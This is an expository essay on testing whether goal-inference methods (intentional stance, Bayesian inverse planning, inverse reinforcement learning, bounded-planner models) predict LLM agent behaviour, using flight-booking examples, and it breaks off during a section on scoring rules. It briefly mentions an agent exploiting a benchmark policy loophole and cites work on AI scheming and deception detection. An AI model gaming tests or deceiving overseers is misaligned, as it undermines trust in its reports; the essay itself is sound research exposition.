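# Testing whether rational-agent models predict the behaviour of LLM agent scaffolds

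## Rational-agent models and LLM agent scaffolds

A rational-agent model explains what a system does by supposing that the system has a goal and picks actions that serve it. People reason about one another this way, and researchers now apply a mathematical version to AI agents built on large language models (LLMs). *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the main reason for doing so, which is that if an agent behaves as if it had a certain goal, an observer can make reasonable predictions about what it will do in situations that nobody has been able to test. Whether such predictions come true for LLM agents is an empirical question.

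In an invented example, a user tells an agent to book a trip from Boston to Chicago in time for a Friday afternoon meeting. The agent searches for flights, opens the details of a $180 connecting flight and then a $260 direct one, and looks up the user's calendar. An observer who thinks the agent is keeping costs down expects it to book the connecting flight next, while one who thinks it is trying to get the user to the meeting on time expects it to book the direct flight. Someone who has watched many of these agents might ignore its goals and predict that it will ask the user to confirm, because such agents usually do that at this point.

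### The agent loop

A language model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot take actions by itself. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), to become an agent it needs at least memory that carries information from one call to the next and tools that act on the world. Engineers call the program that supplies these a "scaffold" or a "harness". Some authors use "scaffold" for what exists before a run, such as the instructions and tool definitions, and "harness" for the program that then runs it. In practice, the harness keeps rebuilding the instructions and tool definitions during the run, so it is simplest to call the surrounding program the harness, and the model and harness together an LLM agent scaffold, or agent.

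*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's software agent, and a booking agent would run in much the same way. The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of the available tools and their arguments, notes on permissions and the local environment, and finally the user's request. It sends this prompt to the model, which outputs either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a search for flights on Friday morning. If the output is a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call, which ends the turn.

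The prompt therefore grows with every step, and every model has a limit on how much text it can process at once. When a Codex conversation passes a set length, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. Late in a long run, a booking agent that worked the same way could be using a summary that omits the user's remark about hating early flights. An observer with the full log would then have information about the task that the model no longer had.

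### States, actions and policies

To predict precisely what an agent does next, an observer has to define its states and actions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for an LLM agent that crosses a small grid. The state is the square the agent stands on, and an action is a move up, down, left or right. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

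In the grid task, the state is easy to define because the agent receives the whole map at every step. In the travel task, the full state of the world includes every fare and every empty seat, and most of that never enters the prompt. For predicting the next output, it is more useful to treat the prompt itself as the state, including all the earlier calls and results that the harness has kept. An action is a tool call with its arguments, or the message that ends the turn. This definition still leaves open how much detail to include when describing an action. "Searches for flights" and "searches for flights leaving Boston before 10 a.m." can describe the same step, and the first is far easier to predict.

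The policy is probabilistic because models generate text by sampling. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word), and the program draws one. A different draw early on can lead to a different tool call, whose results change every later prompt. Arghal and colleagues ran their agent ten times on each grid, at a sampling temperature of 0.7 (which controls how widely the draws range), and estimated its policy by counting how often it took each action. They could not use the model's token probabilities instead, because once the model had written out its reasoning, the probability of the action that followed was close to 1, even where another run might have reasoned its way to a different action.

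So one trajectory is only one sample of how an agent might behave. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts at a task, which will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

### Utility and expected utility

A utility function puts a number on each outcome to stand for how much the agent is supposed to want it. Since actions have uncertain results, the standard model of rational choice uses expected utility. For each action, take every outcome it might lead to, multiply the outcome's utility by its probability, and add up:

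EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

The rational agent picks the action with the highest total.

Suppose the direct flight arrives in time with probability 0.98 and the connection with probability 0.70. Arriving in time is worth 100 points, and each $10 of fare subtracts one point. The direct flight then scores 98 − 26 = 72 and the connection 70 − 18 = 52, so the model predicts that the agent books the direct flight. If each $10 subtracts five points instead, the direct flight scores 98 − 130 = −32 and the connection 70 − 90 = −20, so the model predicts that the agent books the connection. The instruction to book a trip in time for a meeting does not specify which of these utility functions is right.

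The agent's own probabilities matter as much as its utilities. In Bellot and colleagues' setup, the agent maximises expected utility according to its internal model of the world, which may be wrong. If the booking agent believed the connection was as punctual as the direct flight, the first utility function would score the connection at 98 − 18 = 80, and the agent would book it despite caring a great deal about the meeting. An observer who saw only the booking could not tell whether the agent was thrifty or misinformed. Inverse planning, which infers goals from actions, has to deal with this ambiguity. Real agents also do not always take the best option, so most versions use the Boltzmann choice rule, under which better actions are more likely but never certain.

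### When attributing a goal is justified

The philosophical case for treating a machine as a rational agent comes largely from Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he imagined a person playing against a chess computer and trying to predict its moves. The player could in principle work from the physics of the circuits or the program's design, but the best chess programs of the day were already too complicated for either. The player therefore had to work out which move would be most rational given the rules and aims of chess, and expect the computer to make it.

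Dennett named this the intentional stance, and *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) breaks it into steps. The predictor first decides to treat the thing as a rational agent, then works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose. The predictor works out what it ought to want on the same basis, then predicts that it will act to get what it wants in light of what it believes. Dennett holds that attributing beliefs and desires in this way is justified when the predictions are reliable, and that being a believer consists only in being predictable in this way.

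That sounds too generous, as Dennett himself objected. A lectern could be treated as an agent whose one desire is to stay where it is, which correctly predicts that it will stay there. But everybody already knew that the lectern would not move, so the supposed desire adds no predictive power. Likewise, a goal model has to predict an LLM agent's behaviour better than an observer could without it.

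MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantify the idea in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. In their example, a mouse goes towards cheese, placed to its left or right, 80% of the time. They score a forecast by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so values nearer zero are better. The best forecast that assumes the mouse wants cheese scores −0.50 and a coin flip scores −0.69. The difference, 0.19, measures how strongly the mouse's behaviour is directed at the cheese. A mouse that always went to the cheese would produce a difference of 0.69. Random choice is an easy baseline to beat, though. An agent that called travel tools at random would hardly ever book a flight, so a forecast based on almost any sensible goal would do better. The observer who predicts a request for confirmation purely from experience of similar agents is much harder to beat.

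Dennett expected the predictions to be useful but not exact. In a typical chess position, the stance narrows dozens of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen. For the booking agent, a comparable prediction might be that it will choose one of the two flights it opened and leave the user's hotel reservation alone. Dennett also observed in the 1971 paper that when such a prediction fails, people revise their guess about what the agent knew, or how it weighed its goals, well before they doubt that it is rational. An observer who can make these revisions can fit a goal to nearly any trajectory after the event. The attribution therefore gains support only when it predicts actions that the observer had not yet seen.

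Some researchers already assume that rational-agent models predict how LLM agent scaffolds behave. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of how agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing the task, defends attributing goals to agents on Dennett's grounds. It argues that inferring a goal from the first half of a run makes forecasts of the second half far better, and that this usually holds in its experiments. This is plausible, but the paper gives no figure, and one would need to know how large the improvement was and what the forecast without a goal looked like.

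### Competence, predictability and internal goals

People often confuse three claims about an agent: that it completes its task, that a model that assigns it a goal predicts its actions, and that the agent represents a goal internally.

Whether an agent has completed a task depends on the result. In the flight-booking example from Anthropic's guide, the agent may say it has booked the flight, but the task is complete only if the reservation exists in the database. A grader can check that without any theory of the agent's goals.

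Competent agents can be hard to predict. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy while working on a flight-booking problem from a customer-service benchmark. It failed the test as written but got the user a better result than the test's designers had planned for. An observer who knew exactly what the goal was could easily have missed that move because they hadn't spotted the loophole. Conversely, an agent that is failing can be easy to predict. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, compared models across several harnesses and found 48 runs in which the model Kimi K3 kept issuing the same edit command with its required content missing, until the harness shut the run down. After the second identical failure, the next was easy to predict by assuming that Kimi K3 would repeat itself, whereas a rational-agent model that assumed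 it was trying to finish its task would have predicted a corrected command.

The claim about internal goals concerns what happens inside the model, and Dennett separated claims of this kind from prediction. He held that talk of beliefs and desires picks out a real pattern in behaviour, and that the existence of a matching pattern in the brain that produces it is a further hypothesis. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, likewise treat internal representations and dispositions to act as separate lines of inquiry. Studying a model's internals requires different tools from studying its behaviour. Arghal and colleagues, for instance, trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to test whether their agent encoded a map of the grid and a plan for crossing it.

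Much of the criticism of goal talk is aimed at this internal claim. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) objects that papers on AI "scheming" attribute beliefs and goals to models that the experiments do not justify. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that goal-directedness is not an objective property, and that measures of it show only how well some formal model fits the system. Much of this can be accepted without giving up on prediction, which depends on whether the formal model also fits new behaviour. A forecast that the agent will book the direct flight can be right, and forecasts made with 90% confidence can be right 90% of the time (a property called calibration), even if nothing inside the LLM resembles a wish to arrive on time.

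### Why LLM agents are a hard case

Observers start with a fair idea of what a person or animal wants. If a dog heads for the kitchen counter, we know it likes food, so we can infer that it believes there is food there. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that with language models, both goals and beliefs are uncertain, and many combinations of the two can explain the same actions.

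An LLM agent takes its task as part of its input, as Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. An observer can read that instruction, so inferring a goal from the agent's behaviour is useful only if the inferred goal improves on it. Instructions leave part of the goal unspecified, though. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how one would separate the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it by a certain margin. Similarly, "Book a trip" doesn't specify how much the user would pay to avoid a tight connection. How the agent makes that trade-off will depend largely on tendencies that the model acquired in training, which nobody wrote down as a utility function.

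The harness also affects behaviour. Li and colleagues tested two models on 63 hard command-line tasks. In the OpenHands harness, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 and GPT-6 Astra solved 31. In the PI harness, Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38. Each task counted once, so the five-task lead in OpenHands could be luck, but the nineteen-task gap in PI is hard to attribute to chance. Some of the causes were mundane. PI's command shell has no default time limit, and 34 runs across two of the benchmarks hung on a final command that never returned. It would be wrong to infer from those runs that the agents had stopped caring about the task, because they hung for lack of a timeout.

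Averages can hide such effects. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested the model Qwen on 570 cases in each of two harnesses, with three runs per case, and found no clear difference in overall success rates. Yet on 134 of the cases, the model succeeded in at least two of the three runs under one harness and at most one under the other. Some of these differences are bound to come from ordinary variation between runs, so 134 overstates the harness's effect. The effect of training can also depend on the harness. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which reinforcement learning raised the same model's score by 0.6 points in one harness and 22.6 in another. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) concludes that a coding result is a property of the model and harness together. The same is true of a goal inferred from such behaviour, so it may not hold under a different harness.

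When a goal model fails on an LLM agent, the three main possible causes are limited reasoning, inconsistency and prompt sensitivity. An agent with limited reasoning may pursue the goal but fail to find or carry out a good plan, and the observer mistakes the shortfall for a different goal. An inconsistent agent acts differently in repeated runs from the same starting point, so the observer may infer a different goal each time. A prompt-sensitive agent responds differently to differently worded requests for the same thing. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that can handle "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan".

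## How inverse planning infers a goal from actions

A planner works out which actions would achieve a goal. In inverse planning, an observer sees the actions and infers which goal would have led a planner to choose them. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) compares this to vision, which has to recover a three-dimensional scene from a two-dimensional image. Many goals could produce the same actions, just as many scenes could produce the same image, so the observer needs a prior idea of which goals are likely.

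### The calculation

The observer first lists the goals the agent might have and gives each a prior probability. Equal priors are the obvious choice for an observer who knows nothing else. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) instead gives higher priors to goals that are closer to the agent, on the assumption that agents tend to choose goals they can reach with little effort.

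The observer then works out how good each available action is under each goal. Q(s, a, g) is the value of taking action a in situation s if the goal is g, counting what the agent could do afterwards. Looking up a fare achieves nothing in itself, but it is valuable to an agent that wants a cheap flight because it makes the booking possible. The observer therefore has to plan on the agent's behalf, separately for each goal on the list, and this step usually takes the most computation. NIPE does it with A*, a standard search algorithm that finds the shortest path to a goal.

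The Boltzmann choice rule turns these values into probabilities:

P(a | s, g) = exp(β × Q(s, a, g)) / Σ_b exp(β × Q(s, b, g))

The sum runs over every action b the agent could have taken. An action worth d points more than another is exp(β × d) times as likely, so only differences in value matter. When β is 0 the agent picks at random, and when β is large it nearly always picks the best action.

Bayes' rule then combines the evidence. For each goal, the observer multiplies the prior by the probability of every observed action under that goal, and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

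P(g | a₁ … aₙ) ∝ P(g) × P(a₁ | s₁, g) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, g)

These updated probabilities are the posterior. To predict the next action, the observer works out how likely it is under each goal and averages, weighting each goal by its posterior:

P(next action is a) = Σ_g P(a | s, g) × P(g | a₁ … aₙ)

Suppose a booking agent wants either the cheapest flight (goal A) or the earliest one (goal B), and the observer gives each goal a prior of 0.5. The agent chooses three times between two tool calls, such as sorting the results by fare, which favours A, or by arrival time, which favours B. The call that favours the agent's goal is worth one point more than the other. The agent makes two calls that favour A and one that favours B.

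With β = 1, an agent makes the call that serves its goal with probability 0.73. The three calls therefore have probability 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.144 under A and 0.27 × 0.27 × 0.73 = 0.053 under B, so the posterior probability of A is 0.73. The next call serves A with probability 0.73 × 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.27 = 0.61. An observer who treated A as certain would predict 0.73, which is too confident because there is still about a one in four chance that the goal is B.

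With β = 3, the same three calls give a posterior of 0.95 for A and a probability of 0.91 that the next call favours it. All of the extra confidence comes from assuming that the agent rarely makes mistakes, and the calls are evidence against that assumption. An agent with β = 3 acts against its goal about once in twenty choices, but this one did so at least once in three. Averaged over the two goals, the sequence has probability 0.098 with β = 1 and 0.023 with β = 3. An observer who didn't know which value was right could infer β along with the goal. Starting from equal odds on the two values, that observer would reach a posterior of 0.77 for A and a probability of 0.66 that the next call favours it.

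β also has no meaning apart from the scale of the utilities. If the observer doubles every value and halves β, all the probabilities stay the same. So one can't compare the β of an agent that books flights with the β of an agent that fixes software unless the points are worth the same in both.

Multiplying the likelihoods of the calls in Bayes' rule treats each call as separate evidence about the goal. That is reasonable for a driver at successive junctions, but more doubtful for an LLM agent, because its earlier calls stay in its prompt. If the agent sorts by fare a second time mainly because it sees that it did so the first time, the second call adds little information, and an observer who counts both calls in full will be overconfident about the goal.

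### How well the calculation matches people's judgements

Baker and colleagues proposed inverse planning as an account of how people understand each other, so they tested it against people's judgements. In their first experiment, 16 participants watched a dot move across a grid with three marked places. The instructions described the dot as an intelligent alien. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. The animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely the alien was to be heading for each place. In the second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer stretch of the path and then judged which place the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched complete paths to a single goal and judged which of two routes the alien would take from a new starting point.

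The researchers compared three versions of inverse planning with a simpler rule. In the first version, the alien has one fixed goal. In the second, its goal can change after any move, and in the third, it may need to stop somewhere on the way. Under the simpler rule, the alien's goal is whatever lies in the direction of its latest move. The table gives the correlation between each model's output and people's average ratings, with cross-validation to guard against overfitting.

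| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

These are high correlations, but in the first experiment the latest-move rule did almost as well as the best version of inverse planning. On most paths, the two give the same answer. They differ when, for example, the alien walks around a wall that has a gap in it and then makes a move that would suit either A or B. It would have gone through the gap if it had wanted B, so people rated A nearly twice as likely. Under the latest-move rule, A and B were about equally likely, because the rule ignores the earlier part of the path. For tool-using agents, too, the latest call is probably a good guide to the next one on most steps, so a test of inverse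 planning has to include steps where the earlier calls suggest a different next call.

The third experiment comes closest to testing the prediction of behaviour. The model with changing goals had explained paths best, but even an extended version of it was poor at predicting new ones. It explained each detour as a change of mind, so it did not predict that the same detour would happen again. The model that allowed for a stop along the way could learn that the alien always passed through a certain square, and predict that it would do so from a new starting point. It did not infer a stop from every small deviation, because it gave more complicated goals a lower prior. People did the same, and became surer of a stop when several paths from different places passed through the same square.

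In the first experiment, the fixed-goal model fitted people's judgements best with β = 0.5, and the changing-goal model with β = 2. The fixed-goal model can explain a detour only as erratic behaviour by the alien, so it needs a lower β. A low β can therefore mean that the agent makes many mistakes or that its real goal is missing from the list. If a booking agent kept checking one airline because the user had a loyalty card, an observer who considered only "cheapest" and "earliest" as goals would conclude that the agent was somewhat random.

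These experiments test how people attribute goals. The aliens were dots following paths the experimenters designed, so a model that agreed perfectly with the participants could still be wrong about a real agent.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

A short list of possible goals is enough for a maze with three destinations. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) replaces this list with a reward function, which assigns a number R(s) to every state s. The observer assumes that the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time, and infers the reward function from the agent's actions.

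Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proposed some of the first methods for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assumed that the agent's behaviour was optimal and asked which reward functions would make it so. There are far too many. If every state has a reward of zero, for instance, then everything the agent could do is equally good and whatever it did was optimal. (Later proofs show how general this ambiguity is.) Ng and Russell therefore looked for the reward function that best separates what the agent did from what it could have done instead. When the observer knows the whole policy, the method maximises

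Σ_s [ Q(s, chosen action) − Q(s, best other action) ] − λ × Σ_s |R(s)|

The first part favours a wide gap between the chosen action and the runner-up. The second is a penalty of strength λ that favours simple reward functions, in which most states have a reward of zero. Multiplying all the rewards by ten would also widen the gap tenfold, so the method needs a cap on their size (Brown University lecture slides, 2024). With the cap, the problem is a linear programme, which computers solve quickly.

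The choice of the widest gap is a convention for picking one answer, and nothing guarantees that real agents have such rewards. The method also returns a single reward function with no indication of how uncertain it is. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), fixed this by applying the Boltzmann rule and Bayes' rule to reward functions:

P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) × Π_i exp(α × Q*(sᵢ, aᵢ, R)) / Zᵢ

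Here Q* is the value of an action for an agent that behaves optimally from then on, Zᵢ makes the probabilities of the available actions add up to one, and α plays the same role as β. The calculation is the same as in the flight example, except that the observer considers infinitely many reward functions, so a computer has to sample from the posterior. The prior P(R) can reflect the type of task. For a planning problem, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior under which most states have low rewards and a few have high ones. They also proved that Ng and Russell's method is a special case, which returns the single most probable reward function when the agent is optimal, its whole policy is known, and the prior strongly favours rewards near zero.

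To test the method, they simulated agents on random problems with between 10 and 1,000 states. Some agents had learned a near-optimal policy, and others looked only a fixed number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method recovered rewards substantially closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's method did. Their model assumes that the agent follows a fixed policy that does not change with what it has already done or seen. An LLM agent fits this assumption only if the observer counts the entire prompt as the state, and then the agent hardly ever visits the same state twice.

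Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied a Boltzmann rule to whole trajectories instead of single actions. They describe each trajectory by a list of features, f. For a booking agent, these might be the fare, the arrival time and the number of tool calls. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weights θ, and the probability of a trajectory is

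P(trajectory | θ) = exp(θ · f) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ · f) over all the trajectories the agent could have followed. The method chooses the weights that make the observed trajectories most probable. At that point, the average features under the model equal the average features in the data, so the modelled agent pays the same average fare as the real one. Many other distributions would match the averages as well. This one has the maximum entropy, meaning that it is as spread out as it can be and adds no preferences beyond those needed for the match. The formula is exact when actions have certain results. When they don't, as with a search tool whose results the agent can't foresee, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation.

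Applying the rule to actions can give different probabilities from applying it to trajectories. In an example from Ziebart and colleagues, three equally good routes lead from one place to another, and two of them share their first stretch before splitting. The trajectory model gives each route a probability of one third. The action model gives one half to the separate route, because the first choice is between two roads, and one quarter to each of the others. On the return journey, the action model's probabilities change, although the routes are the same.

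A related problem arises when a tool-using agent can do the same thing through several equivalent calls. Suppose an agent can open the cheap flight with any of three calls but the direct flight with only one, and the two flights are equally good. The action model will then give the cheap flight a 75% probability, just because there are more ways to open it. The observer has to group equivalent calls before applying the model, and the forecast depends on how well the calls are grouped.

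Ziebart and colleagues tested their model on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. They fitted it to a fifth of the usable trips and then predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the one the driver took. A model with Boltzmann noise on single actions reached 77.3%, and one that picked the fastest route reached 72.4%. Most of the accuracy therefore came from knowing the destination and assuming that drivers take the fastest route, while the learned preferences about road types and turns added about six percentage points.

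In work on language models, "inverse reinforcement learning" usually means learning a reward function from human data and then training a model to maximise it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) surveys these methods. They infer people's goals, so inferring an LLM agent's goal would require applying the same mathematics to the agent's own behaviour.

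### Goal recognition from plan costs

A separate line of research comes from automated planning, where the usual problem is to find a cheap sequence of steps to a stated goal. In 2010, Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner showed how to recognise goals with an ordinary planner. For each candidate goal, the planner finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions and the cheapest plan that avoids them. If including the actions makes the plan much more expensive, they are poor evidence for that goal. A Boltzmann-type formula converts the difference in cost, Δ, into a probability:

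P(actions | goal) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × Δ))

Suppose the booking agent looks up the user's calendar, and each tool call subtracts one point. An agent that only wants the cheapest fare needs three calls without the calendar and four with it, so Δ is 1 and, with β = 1, the probability that it opens the calendar is 0.27. An agent that wants to get the user to the meeting on time needs four calls with the calendar and six without it, because it has to find out the time some other way, so Δ is −2 and the probability is 0.88. If the two goals were equally likely before the lookup, the probability that the agent has the meeting goal is now 0.77.

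This requires solving only two planning problems per goal, which any good planner can do, rather than computing what the agent would do in every possible situation. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) points out the method's weakness, which is that it assumes the goal is always achievable. Suppose the booking agent spends the whole budget on a non-refundable ticket that arrives after the meeting. No plan that includes this purchase gets the user there on time, so the method rules out the meeting as the goal. A person watching would think it more likely that the agent had made a mistake.

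### Agents with limited planning

Boltzmann noise doesn't explain such blunders very well. The rule makes worse mistakes less likely, so serious errors are rare. It also samples each action separately, so errors are scattered along the trajectory and the agent returns to the best course at the next step. Agents that plan badly make systematic errors, whereas Boltzmann noise, as NIPE acknowledges, suits deviations that are not systematic.

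Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model the planning itself. Their simulated agent searches for a plan but stops after examining a limited number of possible states, with the limit drawn at random each time. It then follows its partial plan towards a state that looked promising, and plans again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The search is also slightly random, so the agent doesn't always explore the best option first.

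One of their examples is a puzzle in which an agent needs keys to open the doors between it and a gem. The agent uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the gem, but gets stuck because it should have collected two other keys first. A planner with unlimited search would almost never do this, so an observer who assumes the agent plans that way takes the move as strong evidence that it wants something else. A planner that looks only a few steps ahead would naturally open the door, and an observer who assumes this kind of planner can conclude that the agent wants the gem and has failed to get it. The model also accounts for backtracking, and for long stretches when the agent follows a bad plan because it doesn't reconsider until the plan runs out.

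To infer the goal, their algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses, each made up of a goal and a partial plan. It extends the plans as new actions come in and drops the hypotheses that fit badly. This saves computation because the observer plans only as far ahead as the agent has acted. The method inferred goals more accurately than Bayesian IRL and in many domains used orders of magnitude less computation. A later version of the model, in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), combines limited search with Boltzmann noise. The agent uses the search to estimate the value of each action and then chooses among the actions with the Boltzmann rule, so its mistakes can come from poor estimates as well as from noise.

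An observer usually doesn't know how far ahead an agent can plan. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) infer this planning "budget" together with the goal. In their hypothetical example, an agent in a maze chooses an orange star over a blue one when both are easy to find. In another maze, the orange star is no further away, but finding the route takes more search, and the agent settles for the blue one. A model with a limited budget predicts this switch, whereas the Boltzmann rule predicts the same behaviour in both mazes because the routes have the same value.

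Suppose, similarly, that an agent wants the cheapest fare but reads only the first page of results. It will reliably find the cheapest flight if it is on page one and miss it if it is on page two, whether the saving is $10 or $200. A Boltzmann noise model predicts instead that the agent will often miss small savings and rarely miss large ones, on either page. An observer could find out which model is right by moving the cheapest flight from one page to the other, and so learn whether a puzzling booking reflected what the agent wanted or how far it had looked.

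Jacob and colleagues tested this on simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in a maze with five exits. In situations held back from fitting, their budget model predicted the agent's next move correctly 44% of the time, against 20% for a Boltzmann model. It also recovered the agents' budgets almost perfectly, while the fitted β was about the same for all five budgets and so did not show how well the agents planned. The test favoured the budget model, because the simulated behaviour came from the same kind of model that was then fitted to it. On human data from chess games and a colour-naming game, the budget model matched or beat the Boltzmann model, and it inferred higher budgets for more skilled players. This is a weaker result than the one from the maze, so it would be unwise to expect accuracy to double on agents whose planning nobody has programmed.

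However hard an agent thinks, it can make mistakes because it has false beliefs or because its preferences change as a reward gets closer. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman (2016) extended inverse planning to both cases. To account for false beliefs, the observer looks for a pair of a goal and a belief that would make the actions sensible. An agent that walks to a closed restaurant may want to eat there and not know that it is closed. Such an agent will make the same mistake every time until somebody corrects it, whereas Boltzmann noise predicts occasional mistakes that continue after the correction. Observers of LLM agents have plenty of reason to consider false beliefs. If the harness has cut the user's remark about hating early flights from the prompt, the agent may book a 6 a.m. departure every time until the user repeats the remark.

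A model of an agent whose preferences change with time needs a formula for how much the agent discounts the future. In hyperbolic discounting, a reward of U after a delay of t is worth U / (1 + k × t), where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1 and somebody sets out for a healthy meal worth 30, six minutes away. After four minutes, they will pass a shop selling a doughnut worth 20. At the start, the meal is worth 30/7 = 4.3 and the doughnut 20/5 = 4, so they head for the meal. At the door of the shop, the doughnut is worth 20 and the meal only 30/3 = 10, so they go in. Somebody who foresees this might take a longer road to avoid the shop. In a model with Boltzmann noise instead of discounting, the first person's change of course would be chance and the second person's detour a waste of time. The discounting model predicts that each person will do the same again whenever the shop is on the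 way.

It can also help to separate errors in choosing a plan from errors in carrying it out. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) does this for robots that learn a task from a few demonstrations, using one Boltzmann rule for the choice of strategy and another for the movements. After a single demonstration, the system's success rate on new scenes was 34 percentage points higher than that of systems without this kind of inference, though a vision-language model that proposes possible intentions also contributes to the result. For an LLM agent, the corresponding distinction is between a poor strategy and a tool call with a missing argument, and only the poor strategy is much evidence of what the agent is trying to do.

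Each of these models allows for more mistakes by the agent, which makes its goal harder to infer. If an agent books an expensive flight, it may be indifferent to money, or it may have searched too little or wrongly believed that the cheap flight was full. The more kinds of error the observer allows for, the more goals remain possible, and the more varied the behaviour the observer needs to see to identify the right one.

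The observer also has to choose the kinds of error in advance. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, object that real people show all of these failings at once, along with many that nobody has modelled. They propose collecting examples of behaviour for which the reward is already known and training a neural network to infer reward directly from behaviour, without any theory of how reward produces behaviour. In simulated robot tasks, this worked even when the demonstrations were very poor. Such data would be easy to collect for LLM agents, because anyone can tell an agent to find the cheapest flight and record a thousand runs. However, the agent may pursue goals that the instruction doesn't capture, and the method relies on new behaviour coming from the same distribution as the training examples. Li and colleagues found that performance varied considerably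 between harnesses, so a network trained on runs from one harness might well infer the wrong reward for an agent in another.

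## How to score a prediction made from an inferred goal

The booking agent made two calls that favoured the cheapest flight (goal A) and one that favoured the earliest (goal B). An observer could say its goal was to make exactly those three calls in that order. That goal fits perfectly but doesn't predict the fourth call. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a goal like this can be found for any agent that always acts the same way in the same situation. Their measure avoids the problem by having the observer define goals over outcomes, such as the fare paid, instead of actions. Even so, an observer with a long list of goals about fares, times and airlines could explain three calls in many ways, so each goal has to be tested on behaviour that wasn't used to choose it.

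### Levels of difficulty

The easiest test is to predict the next step of the same run. Agents repeat themselves, so an observer can do well by continuing the pattern in the log. A new run of the same task starts with an empty log, but the flights and prices are the same, so an observer who has memorised the usual order of calls still has an advantage. The inferred goal becomes much more useful in a new task, with other cities and fares, because the observer has to work out what the agent would do with options it has never had. A reworded prompt tests whether the inferred goal depends on the wording. In a new scaffold, the tools may have different names and return different results, so little besides the goal can carry over. Bellot and colleagues have proved limits on how well anyone can predict an agent's behaviour in a new environment from its past behaviour.

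Test episodes can be new and still repeat material from the data used to fit a model. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026) tests forecasts on 160 fresh episodes with new starting states, but the agents discuss the same four questions as before, and the paper states that this does not test forecasts on new questions. Grid worlds have a similar problem because an agent repeatedly passes through the same squares. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, dealt with this by splitting the data by state, so that no state used to fit their model appeared in the test.

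Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested predictions at several levels of difficulty, though they studied beliefs rather than goals and single answers rather than tool use. In one of their three domains, a language model read a patient's details and answered 16 differently framed prompts about kidney disease, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. The researchers used some of the answers to infer a single number, the model's degree of belief that the patient was ill, and used that number to predict the other answers. This worked well for the most capable models, and it still worked when the type of framing, the domain, or both were new. For weaker models, the predictions started out less accurate and got much worse at the harder levels. Accurate predictions on familiar prompts are therefore weak evidence of accuracy on new ones,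 which has to be tested separately.

### Scoring rules

Accuracy is the share of predictions in which the agent took the action the observer thought most likely. It ignores how confident the observer was. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) argues that accuracy marks each prediction right or wrong even when the outcome was inherently uncertain. An agent that samples its actions produces such outcomes.

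The log score, or log loss when lower is better, uses the probability p that the observer gave to the action the agent actually took:

log loss = −ln p

A forecast of 1 that comes true costs nothing, a forecast of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a forecast of 0.09 costs 2.41. An observer who gives an action zero probability and then sees it happen has an infinite loss. The Brier score is gentler. For a yes-or-no event it is

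Brier score = (p − o)²

where p is now the forecast for the event and o is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. With more than two actions, the observer adds up the squared differences for all of them.

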